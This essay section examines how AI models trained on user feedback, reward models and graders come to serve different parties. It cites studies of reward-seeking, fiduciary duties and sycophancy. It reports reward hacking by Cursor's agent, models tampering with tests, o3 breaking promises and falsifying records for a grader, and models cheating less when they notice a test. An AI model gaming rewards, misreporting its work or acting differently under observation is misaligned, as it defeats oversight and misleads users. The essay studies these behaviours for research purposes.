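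By March 2026, Cursor was training a full coding agent, Composer, on its users' reactions as they came in. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects reactions to the current version, adjusts the model, tests it and can release the result about five hours after the cycle began. The team wanted to avoid simulating users, because people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but both measures reflect the quality of the work more closely than a heart reaction does.

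The agent also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

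At Meta, a reward model trained on users' thumbs ratings undervalued clarifying questions, while at Cursor a reward based on users' reactions led the model to ask too many. Jackson and colleagues trace Cursor's problem to a quirk in the company's formula for turning reactions into reward, though programmers and people chatting with AI characters may well differ in how many questions they want. Even when every judgement comes from users, the developer decides what counts as a judgement, how long to wait for it and how to interpret a lack of reaction.

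Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward can miss faults that users don't notice. A programmer soon notices when the agent stops writing code, but may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for years, and that edit would count as a success.

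### What a click leaves out

A thumbs-up is much hastier than the considered rating that Christiano's agent predicts, and it has a different purpose. Hugh knows that his rating guides what Arthur does, whereas someone who sends a heart after "good night" is probably just being polite. Someone who continues a chat may not be judging the assistant at all, and may be continuing because the last answer was wrong.

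Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence that a thumbs-up can differ from considered approval. They used AI models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that a chat might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

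In about 50 instances, these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The technology news site The Decoder reports that approval fell below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts. But most of the people who had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated went on believing it, so they would presumably have given the same thumbs-up a month later.

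These figures are correlations. People who ask about their relationships may be more inclined to give a thumbs-up whatever the reply says, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may like to defer. Using a model to judge replies instead of users might not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

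Another difference would remain even if users considered every click carefully. When a company pools its users' reactions, the thumbs-up that shapes the reply to the baker comes from other people, who were rating replies to their own messages. They are third parties to her, much as raters are, although they may resemble her more and had real needs when they clicked. They knew nothing about her lease or her wish for blunt feedback. With user feedback, the person who approves is the person served only if the system learns from each user separately, or learns how strongly to follow what each user asks for. The products above mostly learned what pleases people on average.

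### Whether developers owe users loyalty

What a developer owes its users matters if it must interpret their reactions. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers often owe users the duties of a *fiduciary*, someone such as a trustee who makes decisions about another person's important interests and must put that person's interests first.

The argument starts from three features of long-term use. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't inspect the training or check that it serves them, and over months they come to rely on the product. Lange thinks the decisive step is an *undertaking* to act for the other person, since an employer has similar power over employees without being their fiduciary. A developer makes such an undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive to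 the user's interests and invites the user's trust, even if the fine print denies any such promise.

One of the resulting duties is loyalty, which forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's. Another is care, which requires competent and informed judgement. Lange applies them to three kinds of measure that a developer might train on:

- A measure of whether users benefit creates no conflict, and training on it is what loyalty requires.
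- A measure of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up, is an imperfect guide to users' interests. Relying on it is at first a problem of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the measure misleads and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.
- A measure of engagement tied to retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start, because it connects decisions about the user to something the developer wants for itself.

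On this view, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update was mainly a failure of care, while choosing HH partly because people came back to it daily was closer to a conflict of loyalty. Meta's use of hearts falls between the two, because hearts are a sign of satisfaction but the company chose them with retention in mind. The AI characters are the clearest conflict of loyalty, because their declared goal was engagement.

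A trustee who invests her client's money in a business she profits from breaches her duty of loyalty even if the investment succeeds, because the client was entitled to a decision that didn't depend on her profit. A developer should therefore remove such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it should keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, and by letting outsiders review the result. If that fails, Lange says the activity must stop. He expects AI companies to find such conflicts harder to manage than financial advisers do, because an adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, while the conflict in a model trained for engagement is part of the training target.

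Lange's duty of good faith also restricts developers who mean well. Suppose a company decides that people need more criticism and makes its assistant push back more often. It announces the change in advance and accepts some loss of engagement. Lange thinks the company would still wrong existing users who never agreed to be improved in this way. A user who had set the assistant to be gentle could complain, though the baker hardly could, since she asked for bluntness.

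The best reply comes from a debate about earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. Lange cites the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who objected that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest and that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid the business of a company that earns its money from attention, and loosening the duty enough to permit that business may leave it forbidding very little. The reassuring word "fiduciary" could also make stronger regulation seem unnecessary.

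Lange answers that his proposal is narrower, since it covers assistants that people use over long periods, asks for changes inside companies and is meant to add to regulation, not replace it. This answers the worry about regulation better than the one about conflict. By his own account, the proposal already covers a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details, which would include ChatGPT for many of its ordinary users. A review team inside a company that depends on engagement would also have to overrule the people who fund it. Model Behavior was in roughly that position in April 2025 and failed to do so.

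The objection leaves the moral claim mostly intact, because a duty can exist even if companies are unlikely to honour it. A user of Meta's characters might still say that she came to be entertained and wanted engaging replies, and nobody calls a novelist disloyal for writing a book that is hard to put down. That defence seems right for a character in an adventure story, which has not offered to look after anyone's interests. It is much less convincing for an assistant that invites the baker to trust it with her business plan. If its developer had trained it to encourage her because encouraged people come back, Lange would call that a breach of duty even if the bakery did well.

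## Tests of whose judgement finished models follow

Suppose an assistant tells the baker, politely and correctly, that her rent would use up her revenue. A rater might well prefer that reply, the baker might be glad of it, the developer's rules might call for it, and the reward model could score it highly. It is also good advice. A researcher who sees the reply therefore learns almost nothing about which of these things training has taught the assistant to seek, and the same is true of replies to most requests.

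Researchers have to find requests that a model would answer differently depending on whether it aimed to please the user, the developer or the raters, or to get a high score. In an invented example, a baker asks about a lease and writes that she is anxious and hopes to hear that her plan is fine. The developer's rules let the assistant explain a lease but not advise anyone whether to sign it. The assistant's raters have tended to prefer long replies with headings. The assistant can also see, by mistake, that the script that will score its reply gives a point for each use of the word "customer".

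| What training has taught the assistant to seek | The reply to expect |
|---|---|
| Raters' approval | A long, tidy review with the rent in one section among many |
| The user's satisfaction | Her plan is fine |
| Compliance with the developer's rules | The rent would use up her revenue, and a lawyer or accountant should advise her on signing |
| A high score as such | Any text that mentions customers again and again |
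| A good answer | The rent would use up her revenue, so she shouldn't sign |

A real assistant may not fit a single row. It might follow the rules about leases, flatter people about their plans, and look for scoring scripts only when it writes code. A single reply can also have several explanations, since an assistant that calls the plan fine may have got the arithmetic wrong. A better test changes what one party wants, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reply changes.

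### Habit or aim

An assistant could come to write long replies in two ways. Raters may have rewarded length so often that it became a habit, without the model representing raters at all. Or the model may represent whoever judges its replies and write what it expects that judge to like. These two kinds of assistant behave differently only when the judge's taste changes. If the assistant learns that its judges now want short replies, it will keep writing long ones if it is following a habit, and switch to short ones if it is seeking approval.

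*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents whatever scores it and lets its beliefs about the scorer guide what it does. A model can reliably earn high scores without being reward-seeking in this sense.

### Opinions and favourite words

Early studies looked for signs of raters' influence in the opinions that models expressed. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put American survey questions to nine models, all now obsolete, and compared the distribution of each model's answers with the public's. Four of the models had learned only to predict internet text, and their answers were closest to those of people who had lower incomes, held moderate politics, or were Protestant or Catholic. The other five had also been trained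 on human feedback, which could shift a model's answers substantially toward those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

The political leaning of these models' answers could have come from their raters, the developers' guidelines or the example answers in the training data, and this comparison can't separate those influences.

A more basic doubt is whether the models had opinions to measure. According to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), a model's similarity to a social group rises with the *entropy* of the group's answers, meaning how evenly they are spread over the options. A model that answers yes or no at random will match a group that splits 50 to 50 perfectly and a group that splits 80 to 20 badly, though it has no opinion. The pattern was clearest after the researchers corrected for models' tendency to favour answers in certain positions. Before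 that correction, three of the larger chat models didn't fit the pattern, so randomness may not explain every result.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) studies the same question in reward models rather than assistants. The experiment by Törnberg and colleagues is better evidence that feedback can shift a model's opinions, because it changed only the audience giving feedback, though those audiences were simulated.

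Vocabulary offers another test, because chat assistants are known to overuse words such as "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the Base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model from Meta. Only Instruct had been trained on human preferences. The researchers gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 to continue. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's, while the verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it also used 813 of those more than the papers' human authors did.

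Instruct had also received other training that Base lacked, such as in following instructions and safety, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They had Instruct write many abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

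A lead that small could still matter, because training can magnify it. With τ at 0.02, full optimisation would turn starting odds of 1 to 1 into about 120 to 1.

The lead may not be real, though. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true share could be 50%. (The researchers report this result as highly significant, but the test compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.)

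Another awkward result is that people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers have learned to see the word as a sign of AI writing. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had suggested that people treat "delve" differently from other overused words, and they left "delve" out of the newer experiment.

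If raters do like these words, the reason is still unknown. They may be younger than most readers or speak a different variety of English. They may also skim unfamiliar text and treat impressive words as a sign of quality, the same kind of shortcut as choosing the reply that looks more thorough. Juzek and Ward point out that complaints about "delve" have come mainly from richer countries, so a word that pleased raters may annoy many users. Even so, overusing a word like "underscore" would be a habit, which a model can have without representing raters in any way.

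### A model trained to please its scorer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) deliberately built a model that aims to score well with reward models. They trained it on documents about which responses reward models score highly, including the flaws in that scoring, and rewarded it for exploiting some of those flaws. The model then also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

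Suppose the documents claim that reward models overrate numbered lists and replies that end with a proverb, and the researchers reward only the numbered lists, but the model starts adding proverbs too. Separately learned habits can't easily explain this, because no reward favoured proverbs. The simpler explanation is that the model had learned to write whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

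This shows that a language model can acquire such an aim and apply it to new cases, but not that ordinary assistants have it. The researchers supplied the list of flaws and rewarded the model for exploiting them. An ordinary assistant was probably trained on papers about reward models' tendency to favour long replies, so it may have learned about some of the same flaws, but its developer is at least trying not to reward it for exploiting them. Ordinary assistants would have to be tested directly to find out whether they have the aim.

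### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI used similar documents to test models that nobody had deliberately trained to please a scorer. Their *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's code during training, so it represents the score itself rather than a paid rater.

The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 invented documents. For one copy, the documents claim that the grader likes single quotation marks in code while users like double ones. For the other, they claim the reverse. The choice makes no difference to whether the code works. Both copies then write programs, with no reminder of what they have read, and the researchers calculate:

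gap = share using single quotes when the grader likes them − share using single quotes when users like them

A model that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sided with users would have a gap of −100. If the documents made no difference, the gap would be zero.

The documents have to describe both parties. If they described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to please users might adopt it, assuming users shared it. The researchers saw something like this in an early trial with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. Its documents described only a European law requiring a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

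To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model favoured. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader. That is plausible, but the test may also understate how far a model follows users.

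They then tried two publicly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, together with a version of each that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to write code. Redwood had rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both models had learned to tamper with the tests. These are the gaps between the grader and users for one choice of coding style on short tasks:

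| Model | As released | After learning to tamper with tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 points | 7 points |

The documents were about OpenAI's graders, which may partly explain the small numbers for Kimi. The result for gpt-oss-120b is more striking because this finished model already leaned toward the grader before Redwood trained it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of training, all before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, it leaned further toward the grader as training went on. Its preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend toward the grader was clear on short tasks but mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

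Quotation marks are trivial, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents claimed that the grader wanted finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they claimed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader valued honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done.

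These versions of o3 were unfinished and came from a single training run. The "users" in the documents are programmers in general rather than someone who has just asked for something. The test therefore can't show that the released o3 would have put a grader ahead of the baker.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on LessWrong, describes a more direct conflict. The prompt calls for one kind of number, odd or even, while a hint indicates that the other kind will earn the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model, sometimes even when the instructions stressed that nobody wanted the hint used. One of the researchers who studied these versions comments that they can't tell what the motive was. The model's behaviour would look the same whether it valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something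 else.

### When a business and a user want different things

Conflicts between a business and a user are easier to test in finished products, because businesses usually put their instructions in a system prompt and researchers can write their own. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models on sponsored recommendations, where a business wants the assistant to favour certain products. A user request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) removed the sponsorship effect in every model, but this remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

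This could mean that the models put users ahead of sponsors only when a user asked for something specific. Users who didn't know to ask got the sponsor's recommendation more often. As the title suggests, the format may matter too. A table puts prices side by side, which makes a poor offer hard to promote whatever the assistant has learned to seek.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant that isn't working for a merchant should side with the buyer, such as by showing her alternatives and admitting when nothing meets her requirements. Merchants who want a salesperson would need a separate agent that discloses its commercial role. The same assistant may appear to favor the user in one product and a business in another because its instructions differ.

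Finished models sometimes act against their developer's wishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to say things it knew were false if a system prompt told it to and it judged the harm to be low. For example, a letting agency's chatbot might tell the baker that other tenants are interested in the shop. Anthropic counts this as a decline in honesty, so in these cases the model was following whoever wrote the prompt rather than the company that trained it.

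Tests like these measure whose instructions a model follows when instructions conflict, but not why it follows them. Developers reward models for following instructions, so an assistant that does what the baker asks may be trying to help her, meeting a standard it expects a grader to apply, or acting out of habit.

### What written reasoning can reveal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the judge. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. Such reasoning became more common as o3 learned to solve harder problems. In tests of o3's conduct, the share of samples in which it wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since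 metagaming also grew in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

It seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its staff's Codex use. These figures are reassuring only to the extent that models write down what influences them.

Models don't always mention the grader when they act to please it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. Later training can also change what a model writes without showing whether its motive has changed. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late version to 2.7% in the released one, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI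 couldn't tell whether o3 now behaved well for better reasons or had just stopped writing down the old ones. In another test, which set an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Even explicit reasoning can be hard to classify. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to follow users' preferences because graders will reward that. Someone who saw only the choice would count it as evidence of loyalty to users. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence that a model can represent its grader, but fairly weak evidence of which consideration determined its choice. To find out, researchers have to change the consideration and see whether the action changes.

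Such experiments are harder to run on recent models, which often notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2: in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The card gives little indication of what the model would have chosen had it been unaware of the test.

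peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a quick and tentative check on a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. One added sentence, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The newer model may have been behaving well for whoever was measuring it. It may also have taken the sentence as a sign that the person setting the task cared about honest work, in which case it was responding to what that person wanted.

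Anthropic also looked for internal signs that a model represents a grader, using a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed from the released one. Its researchers translated samples of the model's internal activity into words with a tool that they warn can produce false descriptions, and cross-checked the results with a simpler measurement. In some coding exercises used for training, the activity often appeared to represent that the work would be graded, though the model almost never wrote this down. Usually this representation was passive, but sometimes the model seemed to be shaping its work to suit the grader. Both patterns became more common as training went on.

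The researchers then weakened the model's internal signal for being graded. The content of its solutions stayed largely the same, but its scores fell. It also less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it was following the user's instructions.

The signal was weak when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. Making the training prompts look more like real requests also reduced the three habits, but it reduced awareness of the grader only modestly, so that awareness can't be their only cause. The evidence comes from code, and an assistant may talk about business plans differently. But if the baker's assistant opens with "As you asked, I'll be blunt", it may do so partly because a grader rewarded similar sentences.
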